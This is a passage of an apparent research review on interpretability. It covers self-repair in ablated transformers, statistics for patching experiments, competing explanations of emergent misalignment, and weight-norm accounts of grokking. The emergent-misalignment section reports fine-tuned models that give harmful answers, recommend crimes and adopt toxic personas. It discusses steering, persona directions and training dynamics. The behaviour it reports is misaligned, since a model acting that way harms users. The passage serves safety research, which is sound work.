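Removing a part can change what later parts do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model with 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. They then measured the change in the logit of the model's top answer, both with everything after the layer held fixed (the layer's direct effect) and with the later layers allowed to recalculate (its total effect).

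The total effect was often much smaller than the direct effect, though it should usually have been larger if later layers depended on the missing information. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logits. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top answer's logit but reduced it less when it was already lower.

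If the rest of the model compensates for 70 percent of the loss when a researcher removes a layer, a layer that directly contributes 1 logit seems to contribute only 0.3. The 0.3 is the loss that remains after compensation, whereas the 1 logit is the layer's direct contribution in the intact model, so neither is the single correct measure of the layer's importance.

The share that comes back is not always 70 percent, so that figure shouldn't be used to correct other experiments. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text and found that the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit was higher without the head. They also found that some of the repair is a side effect of normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size before the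 model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves every other contribution larger. This offset roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as only a rough guide.

In GPT-2 small, some of the repair comes from backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing the three main Name Mover heads changes a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the repair on this task to two heads that normally suppress the copied name and have less to suppress once the main heads are gone. The "backup" label is not always right. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that three of the heads that most resemble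 Name Movers contributed about the same whether or not the main heads were present.

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in tests on the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect with and without the main heads present, and look for heads whose effect grows when the main heads are removed. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. It no longer found the backups when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The method requires knowing which heads to remove first.

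Compensation also happens in ordinary runs, when nothing has been damaged. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer just wrote. A layer's direct effect can therefore overstate how much of its contribution remains at the output. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern but does repair itself, so layer-by-layer cancellation can't fully explain self-repair.

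A gap between patching and ablation can also arise without repair. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses a simplified network whose parts add independently to the output. In that network, swapping in a part's value from another run changes the output by the difference between the part's two contributions, but deleting the part removes its whole contribution. If a head contributes 2.0 logits in the original model and 2.5 after fine-tuning, patching the original value into the fine-tuned model changes the output by 0.5, and deleting the head changes it by 2.5. For research on fine-tuning, the patch is the better measure, because deletion also removes what the head contributed before fine-tuning.

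### How certain is the fraction?

Subtracting the effect of a matched control, as Haseeb and Tahir did with random heads, assumes that the total effect is the sum of a general disturbance and the specific effect of the selected heads. For the reasons above, this is only approximately true.

The number of control sets also matters. The selected heads outperformed all ten random sets in each model. If the selection were no better than random, the selected set would still rank first of 11 about 9 percent of the time. Ranking first is therefore weak evidence for any single model, though three such results together are much stronger. Reaching the usual 5 percent threshold for one model by ranking alone requires at least 19 control sets.

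Sampling many answers to a few questions can make a result look more certain than it is. If a researcher samples *n* answers to each of *K* prompts, the squared standard error of the average rate is

σ²/*K* + *w*/(*Kn*),

where σ² is the variance in the true rate between prompts and *w* is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. More answers reduce only the second term. Take nine prompts with 16 answers each, an average rate of 40 percent, and true rates that vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points. Treating the 144 answers as independent gives a standard error of 4.1 points, but the correct figure is 10.5. Using 18 prompts with eight answers each would reduce it to 7.8 at no extra cost. When both conditions use the same prompts, much of this variation cancels, and the relevant variance is that of the patch's effect from prompt to prompt. Resampling whole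 prompts, as Haseeb and Tahir did, takes this into account, although with only nine prompts the resulting intervals tend to be somewhat too narrow.

Recovery fractions can also become enormous when the denominator is small. When Haseeb and Tahir moved heads between models, they left out prompts where the denominator was 0.01 or less, but the remaining ratios for the sports heads in the medical model still averaged 119 percent. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator, over all the prompts, gives about 96 percent. This second method is usually safer because prompts with almost no effect to recover can't dominate the result.

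Rates also have a floor and a ceiling. Log-odds avoid this in principle, but original models often give no misaligned answers, and the log-odds of a zero rate are minus infinity. Suppose a patch lowers misalignment from 40 to 11 percent. On the log-odds scale, the patch removes 47 percent of the effect if the original model's log-odds are −4, but only 22 percent if they are −8 (a rate of about 0.03 percent). The fraction based on rates barely changes, from 76 to 73 percent. A few hundred answers with no misalignment aren't enough to distinguish a rate of 0.03 percent from one several times higher, so the log-odds fraction may be almost unknown. It makes sense to report both fractions, along with the three rates used to calculate them.

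Finally, researchers should choose components using one set of data and test them on another. If none of 368 heads has any effect but each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the largest measured effect will still typically be about 3 points. Haseeb and Tahir avoided this bias by using separate sets of prompts to choose the layer, rank the heads and run the main test.

### A contributor or the main contributor?

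A partial effect supports calling a part "a contributor" if the effect clearly exceeds the matched control on new prompts, the interval over prompts excludes zero, and the patch hasn't simply made the answers incoherent. An effect in one direction is enough, since a part that matters may have no effect in the other. All three sets of heads in Haseeb and Tahir's study meet this standard, though the medical set barely does.

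Calling a part of the change, A, "the main contributor" compares it with all the other changes, so the claim needs evidence from both directions. Removing A should undo more than half of the behaviour, and adding A to the original model should produce more than half. Adding A leaves the model in the same state as restoring everything except A, so if both shares exceed a half, A alone does more than the other changes together. None of the equal partners in the table meets both conditions, not even the one whose removal undoes 79 percent. The intervals for both shares should also lie above a half, and the result should hold on any reasonable scale. Haseeb and Tahir's finance heads meet the removal condition on their nine prompts, at least by the point estimate. The addition condition is untested, because they measured only an internal shift when they applied the inducing patch. The finance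 heads are therefore a contributor and might be the main one.

Two parts of a model can also each account for a very large share of an effect without being rival explanations. Wang (2026, *The Communication Map of a Transformer*) removed one community of attention heads from GPT-2 small, and the model lost 94.7 percent of its ability to copy from its prompt. Deleting two dimensions of the residual stream destroyed 82 to 96 percent of the corresponding ability in six models. The heads probably communicate through those dimensions, so copying needs both.

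If a part's effect is no larger than the control's, the experiment supports neither label. To rule the part out, the researcher would also have to remove the parts most likely to compensate for it.

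## Which explanation of emergent misalignment does the evidence support?

Researchers have proposed at least six explanations of emergent misalignment. They answer different questions, so several can be true. The best-supported view is that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens features the model already had for villains and sarcastic characters, and weakens features for its usual role as a helpful assistant. These changes account for a substantial part of the misalignment when the model is run, though it is less clear why training causes them. The idea that a single direction accounts for misalignment regardless of the training data failed an important test.

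### Stronger personas

During pretraining, before any fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Villains, cynics and liars wrote or appear in some of that text, so representing what such people are like helps the model predict it. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these representations because doing so makes the model more likely to give bad advice, which lowers the training loss. Villains also do many other bad things, so the model starts to misbehave in other ways too.

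To find such representations in GPT-4o, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The most effective was the toxic-persona feature, which responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic-persona feature's activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activity also rose in models trained on only 5 percent bad answers, which had a misalignment score of zero, so it isn't just a by-product of writing misaligned answers.

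Different datasets strengthened different features, which doesn't fit the single character that "persona" suggests. Training on obviously wrong advice strengthened features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. Steering with the toxic-persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but didn't make it less accurate about facts. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern that any one feature produced. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the same research, reports that suppressing the toxic-persona feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

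Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They compared models trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the topic alone. They picked 25 to 39 features per model whose descriptions seemed relevant, and steering with about a fifth of these induced misalignment. As a control, they steered three of the models with random features from the same pool of strongly shifted features. The random features induced misalignment in at most 0.2 percent of answers on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen features.

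That control is a good one because fine-tuning had moved both groups. It also shows that a large shift isn't enough to identify a cause, and the size of a feature's shift didn't predict how well steering with it worked. However, steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, while fine-tuning never produced them more than 35 percent of the time. Steering that strong shows that a feature can cause misaligned answers, but not how much it contributes at the level fine-tuning gives it.

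Removing persona directions from a misaligned model is a better test of that. Mohammed Nadaf did this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. To extract the directions, he ran the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answer twice, first with the speaker described as reckless and then as cautious. Only the description changed, so the difference in activations reflected the persona. Adding these directions to the original model raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 45 percent, while adding a random vector had no effect. But removing them from a misaligned model eliminated only 36 percent of its misalignment, with an interval from 17 to 52 percent.

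Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) extracted a misalignment direction by a different method, and removing it cut misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent. Persona directions therefore contribute to misalignment at run time, but neither result shows that they are the main cause.

The claim that training works through personas is harder to test. Removing Nadaf's directions throughout fine-tuning prevented all misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. A result from Drake and Eberstadt seems to contradict the claim. When they steered Qwen2.5 models away from the persona direction while fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19 to 28 percent in a 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24 to 50 percent in a smaller one. Steering with random directions didn't raise it. But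 training may have compensated for the steering by pushing the weights further towards the persona, the reverse of what happens in preventative steering. In that case, the result would fit the persona account.

Vetter and colleagues also tested the prediction that fine-tuning on text that activates persona features makes a model misaligned. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated three of their features, and many of these were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions, presented as answers to questions, produced at most 4.6 percent misaligned answers, with 32 percent incoherent. When the fine-tuning data was new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the documents, misalignment reached 10.4 percent in Gemma 3, with less than 10 percent incoherence. The same procedure with random documents gave 4.0 percent misalignment. Villainous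 content therefore contributes to misalignment, but so does something about the form of the answers or the way a language model phrases them.

### A weaker assistant

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to Wang and colleagues' work, covers the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. The feature that weakened most is most active on the marker that opens each assistant message, and strengthening it makes answers clearer and more practical. It also brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 percent in every misaligned version of GPT-4o. Vetter and colleagues similarly cut misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 22.9 to 1.7 percent by strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant.

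Many of the features that could restore good behaviour caused little misalignment when OpenAI weakened them in the original model. OpenAI therefore calls these features "protective" and the persona features "drivers". On this view, losing the assistant features makes misalignment easier but isn't enough to cause it.

The test for restoring good behaviour has a weakness, because OpenAI added a fixed amount of each feature instead of the amount fine-tuning had removed. Strengthening the helpful-assistant features enough might override misalignment whatever its cause. Restoring each feature to its original level would show whether its loss had mattered.

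The persona and assistant accounts could also describe the same change, since moving towards one character means moving away from another. Nadaf's persona directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.565 with a direction for the assistant. When he subtracted this overlap from the persona directions and removed what was left of them during training, misalignment still fell to zero. The effect of removing the persona directions therefore doesn't depend on their overlap with the assistant direction, though this experiment also leaves open what else the removal did.

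### One direction for every dataset

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues proposed that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice end up with nearly the same misalignment direction. Nadaf found that training on medical, financial and sports advice changed models' activations in very similar ways. The changes had a similarity of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

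However, all three datasets consist of advice. Li and colleagues extended the comparison to datasets in other formats, using Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model and averaged the cosine similarities between these directions over layers.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
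| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

They also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 percent.

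This is a serious problem for the claim that every dataset leads to the same direction. The increase is odd, though. Removing a direction *u* of length 1 from an activation *h* gives *h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*, so the activation along another direction *v* changes by

*v*·*h*′ − *v*·*h* = −(*u*·*h*)(*u*·*v*).

With *u*·*v* = −0.04, this is only 4 percent of the model's activation along *u*. Removing the insecure-code direction should therefore have barely changed the activation along the medical direction. Perhaps the insecure-code direction contains something that restrains misalignment, such as part of the assistant persona, or perhaps removing any very active direction weakens the model's safeguards. Li and colleagues compared the two removals with no removal, but not with removing an equally active random direction.

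It is also uncertain whether the insecure-code direction represents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code caused consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Drake and Eberstadt found that the fine-tuning method also matters. When they trained a low-rank adapter for Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Full fine-tuning also left the instruction-tuned model further from the persona direction than any adapter did.

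Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning for all 12 models in their main experiment, including the Olmo model trained on insecure code. That model may have learned to write bad code without acquiring much of a persona, in which case its direction would be weak evidence about misalignment in the others. This is only a possibility, since they did find harmful answers in models trained on insecure code. Repeating the comparison with adapters would test it.

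### Why training finds the broad solution

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. A 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues argues that training tends to produce a broader change because it is easier to learn. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the claim this way: the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than the narrow one. Soligo and colleagues trained a model that gave bad advice only about medicine by penalizing changes to its answers on other topics. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned.

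One possible reason is that a rule with a condition is costly when the condition fails. Suppose a broadly misaligned model always gives the bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9. A narrow model does the same for the 95 percent of questions it recognizes as medical, but gives the bad answer a probability of 0.01 for the rest. The broad model's average loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. The narrow model's is

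0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 4.61 = 0.33,

three times as high, even though it fails on only one question in 20. The example assumes that the model sometimes fails to recognize medical questions, which nobody has shown to be what happens in practice.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a narrow solution. They found no strong run that had a similar or lower training loss and was better aligned on other topics. This supports the account, although a different search might have succeeded. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment returned when they trained for longer with their penalty, which also fits the account.

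Drake and Eberstadt found a counterexample using full fine-tuning. Their model learned to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned, even without a penalty. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment, so which solution is easier depends on the data and the training method. They suggest that a persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code when an adapter can make only limited changes, and that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn it without a persona.

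If broad misalignment is easy to learn because the model already represents it, changing the pretraining data should change how far it spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests this directly by pretraining models on artificial tasks and varying the share of misaligned examples from 32.5 to 100 percent. For an easy task, misalignment spread to other domains at a rate of 15 to 18 percent, whatever the share. For a hard task, the ratio of spread to the narrow effect rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Earlier exposure can therefore make broad misalignment easier to learn, but apparently not for every task.

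An example's gradient determines how training on it would change the weights. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 60 percent of the time in a Qwen model and 87 percent of the time in a Mistral model, where chance would give 50 percent. Both models were already misaligned, so this doesn't show why the misalignment began. Nadaf found that in the original Qwen2.5-14B, even a first training step on harmless chat moved the model towards misaligned answers, slightly more directly than a step on insecure code did. Most of that early movement therefore has nothing to do with bad intent.

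### What the data implies about intent

Another explanation is that the model learns from what the examples imply about their author. The main evidence is a control by Betley and colleagues in which users ask for the same insecure code to use in teaching. Models trained on this version were not broadly misaligned on the usual questions, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment. This fits the persona account well, since the apparent intent would affect which kind of character the model learns to imitate.

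The control has held up only partly. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on the teaching data, but mainly when the test prompts also mentioned teaching. Nadaf found that Qwen2.5-14B models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the teaching data, which is the opposite of the expected pattern. After the first training step, there was a small effect in the expected direction, with insecure code raising the preference for misaligned answers about 7 percent more than the teaching data did. By step 375, any such difference had disappeared from the model's answers.

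Even where the control works, the result may depend on how probable the answers were under the original model, rather than on the intent behind them. The original model may already be more likely to write insecure code when a teacher asks for it, which would leave fine-tuning with less to change. Inoculation prompting could work in the same way, by making the bad answers more probable during training. Researchers could test this by comparing datasets whose answers are equally improbable under the original model but imply different intentions. For example, the assistant in one dataset might make mistakes because it is a beginner, and the assistant in the other might make the same mistakes on purpose.

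### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that researchers should see emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization, which is strongest on prompts similar to the training data. They collected 822 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, that a small model had answered harmfully when told to be evil. For each question *x*, they took the original model's activation *h*(*x*) at the last token and compared it with *c*, the average activation over the training prompts:

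distance = 1 − cos(*h*(*x*), *c*).

They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score the harmfulness of its answers. They sorted the questions by distance into groups of up to 20 and correlated each group's distance with its average harmfulness. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, so fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. For the original models, it averaged only −0.07. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict how aligned a model's answers will be afterwards.

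The figure of −0.73 sounds stronger than it is, because averaging over 20 questions removes most of the variation between them. If the relationship is linear with correlation *r* for single questions, and everything else that affects harmfulness is independent, the correlation between group averages is roughly

*r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/20).

On these assumptions, a group correlation of −0.73 corresponds to about −0.23 for single questions, so distance accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in harmfulness between questions. Li and colleagues also reported the best layer for each model, although they found the pattern in many layers.

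Distance may partly reflect how open-ended a question is. In the medical, financial and sports datasets, open-ended questions tended to be closer to the training data, and they also give a model more freedom to say something harmful. Open-ended questions didn't tend to be closer to the insecure code data, so open-endedness can't explain the correlation there. Distance also poorly predicted the effect of paraphrasing a question or adding random tokens, with average correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the harmfulness scores did better, with average correlations between 0.33 and 0.75.

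More fundamentally, distance from the training prompts can help explain where misalignment appears, but not why training produces it. Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure datasets contain the same user prompts, so *c* is the same for both, and every test question is equally far from each. Yet only the insecure data makes models broadly misaligned, so something about the answers must cause the misalignment.

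### Does this refute the persona account?

Li and colleagues also tried to test the persona account directly. They made four original models behave badly, using either a system prompt telling them to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. They measured the correlation between harmfulness and distance on 2,000 unfiltered questions and compared it with that for models fine-tuned on insecure code.

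| Model | Fine-tuned | Evil system prompt | Evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | −0.645 | −0.663 | 0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | 0.693 | 0.720 |

They emphasize the averages, which are −0.745 for fine-tuning and −0.082 for the system prompt, and conclude that emergent misalignment differs from adopting an evil persona. But the system prompt average is near zero mostly because Olmo and Gemma had opposite results. In Olmo, the evil system prompt produced almost exactly the same pattern as fine-tuning.

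Defenders of the persona account can also reply that a system prompt is a poor substitute for a learned persona. A prompt to be evil applies to every question, whereas the fine-tuning data contain bad behaviour only in certain contexts. A model could learn a persona that is more active in contexts similar to those in the data, like the "conditional personas" that Dubiński and colleagues describe. Harmfulness would then fall as contexts became less similar to the data, which is what Li and colleagues found.

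Their results do refute the simple version of the account, in which the model becomes the same evil character everywhere. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) reach a similar conclusion from different evidence. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave answers near the top of the rating scale, and these differed markedly from the answers the original models gave when playing toxic characters. Costa and Vicente suggest that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to simulate different characters consistently.

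However, the defenders' reply makes the persona account harder to test, because if a persona can be active to any degree in any context, almost any pattern of misbehaviour fits the account. To avoid this problem, researchers would need to choose the persona features in advance and measure their activity on each question. If the reply is right, that activity should fall with distance, and holding it at its original level should remove most of the relationship between distance and harmfulness. If the relationship remained, distance would be affecting harmfulness in some other way. None of these studies has made that measurement.

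### Which accounts really compete?

Sorting the accounts into run-time claims and training claims removes most of the apparent disagreement.

| Account | Claim about run time | Claim about training |
|---|---|---|
| Persona features | Stronger persona features cause misaligned answers | Strengthening them helps the model fit bad examples |
| Assistant features | Weaker assistant features fail to prevent misaligned answers | None |
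| Shared direction | The same direction carries misalignment in every model | Different datasets all lead to that direction |
| Easier solution | None | A broad change fits the data more easily than a narrow one |
| Implied intent | None | The model learns what sort of author would write the examples |
| Distance | None | Training has most effect on prompts like the training prompts |

Several explanations of emergent misalignment could be true at once, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the others. Bad advice could imply a malicious author, the model could already have features for such authors, and strengthening those features could be the easiest way to fit the data. The misalignment could still be worst on questions that resemble the training prompts.

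The persona and assistant accounts conflict only over how much each change matters. To test this, researchers could set the persona features in the original model to their fine-tuned levels, then the assistant features, then both. OpenAI's steering experiments suggest that the persona features would have more effect alone, but those experiments didn't use the fine-tuned levels. If neither change did much alone but the two together caused misalignment, neither could be singled out as the real cause.

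The evidence is more divided on whether misalignment from code and misalignment from advice share a mechanism. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues reduced both by suppressing the same feature. In Olmo, the insecure-code direction made the model trained on medical advice worse. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different models and different methods of finding the direction. The studies don't include the experiment that would decide the question, which is to extract persona directions from the original Olmo and remove them from both fine-tuned versions, with equally active random directions as a control. If misalignment fell in both, the two could share a mechanism even though the directions Li and colleagues extracted barely align.

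Nadaf tested the implied-intent account against the rival explanation that broad misalignment is a by-product of the weight changes. He kept the amount of bad data fixed but spread it over four domains instead of one. Someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives it on one, so the intent account predicts more misalignment from the four-domain data. If misalignment were only a by-product of separate changes, combining adapters trained separately on each domain should have about the same effect as training on all four together.

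Training on all four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than the combined adapters did, about a tenth of the total increase. But when Nadaf also counted the change in the log-probability of aligned answers, the sign of the difference reversed. The model trained on all four domains gave misaligned answers 26.9 percent of the time, compared with an average of 15.4 percent after training on a single domain, but this difference was not statistically significant.

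## Does the size of the weights explain grokking?

In small networks without normalization layers, the size of the weights strongly affects when grokking happens. There is much less evidence that it determines whether a network generalizes, and it doesn't explain which algorithm the network learns. Researchers usually measure size by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

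### The algorithm doesn't explain the delay

The best-established part of the explanation is the rotation algorithm for modular addition. Besides the ablations described earlier, Nanda and colleagues found evidence for it in the network's weights and activations. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had an appreciable size, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that converts neuron activations into logits had a similar structure, since ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced it with an error of less than 0.55 percent of its norm.

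The activations also fit the account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activation. Replacing those activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 percent. But when Nanda and colleagues removed the part of the activations that lay along the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

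The case is strong because each kind of evidence shows something the others don't. The weights show that the network can carry out the rotation, the activations show that it computes the right intermediate quantities, and the replacements show that its answers depend on those quantities.

Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to track training with two progress measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its logits. The excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. Removing a few frequencies should raise the loss only slightly if the network has memorized the answers, but a lot if it uses rotation.

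In the main run, the network had memorized the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, the ordinary training and test losses barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was building the rotation algorithm while it still got most unseen pairs wrong. Its test performance didn't jump until it lost the memorized solution, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes.

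This describes what happens during the delay, but not why the delay lasts thousands of passes instead of hundreds. Nanda and colleagues repeated the run with four other random seeds. All five networks finished memorizing by about 1,400 passes and learned versions of the same algorithm, but they generalized at different times. Networks trained on at least 60 percent of the pairs also learned the algorithm, with no delay. (Researchers disagree about which algorithm some other networks learn for this task, but these comparisons don't depend on that.) Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

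### Two accounts based on weight size

*Omnigrok* attributes the delay to the time a network needs to shrink its weights. For each weight norm, the paper finds the solution with the lowest training loss and measures its test loss. Plotted against the norm, the training loss looks like an L: it is high for very small norms and then stays near zero. The test loss looks like a U, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm *w*₁. A network with a larger norm can therefore fit every training example and still do badly on new ones. If weight decay shrinks the norm by a small fraction γ at each step, starting from *w*₀, the network reaches *w*₁ after about

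*t* = ln(*w*₀/*w*₁) / γ steps.

This formula can't fully explain the behavior of Nanda and colleagues' network. There γ was 0.001, so decay alone would have shrunk the weights about 3,000-fold during the 8,000 steps between memorization and the jump. Weights that small couldn't fit the training data, so fitting the training examples must have counteracted the decay for most of that time. *Omnigrok* allows for this with a second stage, in which the effect of the examples partly offsets the decay and the network slowly moves towards a better representation. The duration of each stage is inversely proportional to the weight decay. In the paper's experiments, this relation held over a wide range of decay strengths for modular addition, but only over a roughly tenfold range for recognizing handwritten digits.

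The account also suggested ways to create and remove grokking. Networks that recognize handwritten digits don't normally grok, but one trained on only 1,000 images, with unusually large initial weights, fitted the images quickly and generalized much later. In modular addition, starting a transformer with smaller weights and holding their norm at 80 percent of the usual initial value nearly eliminated the delay.

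Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, consider the norm each solution needs rather than the network's total norm. They suppose that a network contains a memorizing circuit and a general circuit, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm. Larger logits keep lowering the training loss even after the network gets every training example right, while weight decay penalizes the norm. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by moving norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

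Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data, because a memorizing circuit has to store every example. Suppose the general circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce certain logits, however many examples there are, and the memorizing circuit needs 20 for 1,000 examples and 40 for 4,000. The weight-decay penalty is proportional to the squared norm, so it is lower for the memorizing circuit with 1,000 examples (400 against 900) and lower for the general circuit with 4,000 (900 against 1,600). The two circuits are equally efficient at a critical dataset size somewhere in between.

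This theory predicted an effect that Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on every pair until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was smaller than a critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero. Networks often forget when they train on new material, but these networks saw only examples they had already trained on. The strength of weight decay barely affected the critical size, as the theory also predicted.

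Partial generalization is weaker evidence, because the theory allowed for it but did not require it. If the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might end up with a mixture of them and generalize only partly. At least six of 200 runs clearly did so, but Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the partial cases would have generalized fully with more training.

Circuit efficiency is a better explanation of why a network would eventually switch to the general solution than of why the switch takes so long. The theory assumes that the network learns the general circuit more slowly than the memorizing one, and Varma and colleagues list why it does so as an open question.

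### Grokking without weight decay

Both accounts need something that lowers the norm or favours efficient circuits. Weight decay does this, but the transformers described earlier that learned addition modulo 97 eventually generalized without it. *Omnigrok* also reports a network, trained to predict a property of molecules, whose test loss dropped late and sharply with zero weight decay. Its initial weights were three times the usual size.

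Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent also tends toward efficient circuits without weight decay, but more weakly, which would explain why generalization takes so much longer in that case. Unless someone measures this tendency independently, though, it could be used to explain almost any example of grokking without weight decay.

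In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report grokking without weight decay and with a weight norm that rises throughout training. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is fundamental to grokking. However, each network was trained on addition or subtraction modulo 107 partly by matching the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. Without a teacher or weight decay, networks trained on 30 percent of the pairs did not generalize in 15,000 steps. The experiment shows that a network can reach a general solution while its norm rises, but not that networks grok this way when they learn from examples alone.

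A rising norm also doesn't directly contradict circuit efficiency, which compares the norms two circuits need to produce the same logits. Without weight decay, the logits can keep growing, and this tends to raise the norm whichever circuit produces them.

Other counterexamples don't involve a teacher. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 study in which Golechha found grokking on images and film reviews outside the expected range of norms. In some cases, grokking occurred without weight decay and while the norm was rising. Kumar and colleagues (2024) also demonstrated grokking without regularization. They attribute the delay to the network first fitting the data with its initial features and only later learning new ones.

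Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that a delay can arise without weight decay in a very simple model. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1, a useful feature equal to ε*y*, and *d* noise features that have nothing to do with the label. The model's output is

*uv* × (useful feature) + **w** · (noise features),

where training adjusts *u*, *v* and the vector **w**. If *d* is a little less than the number of examples *n*, the model can quickly fit most of the training labels by exploiting chance patterns in the noise. The useful feature has a small scale ε, so its coefficient *uv* grows slowly, on a timescale of

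1 / (2ε(1 − *d*/*n*)).

With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, this is 500 units of training time. A signal ten times as strong would reduce it to 50. Test accuracy stays low until the useful feature outweighs the noise.

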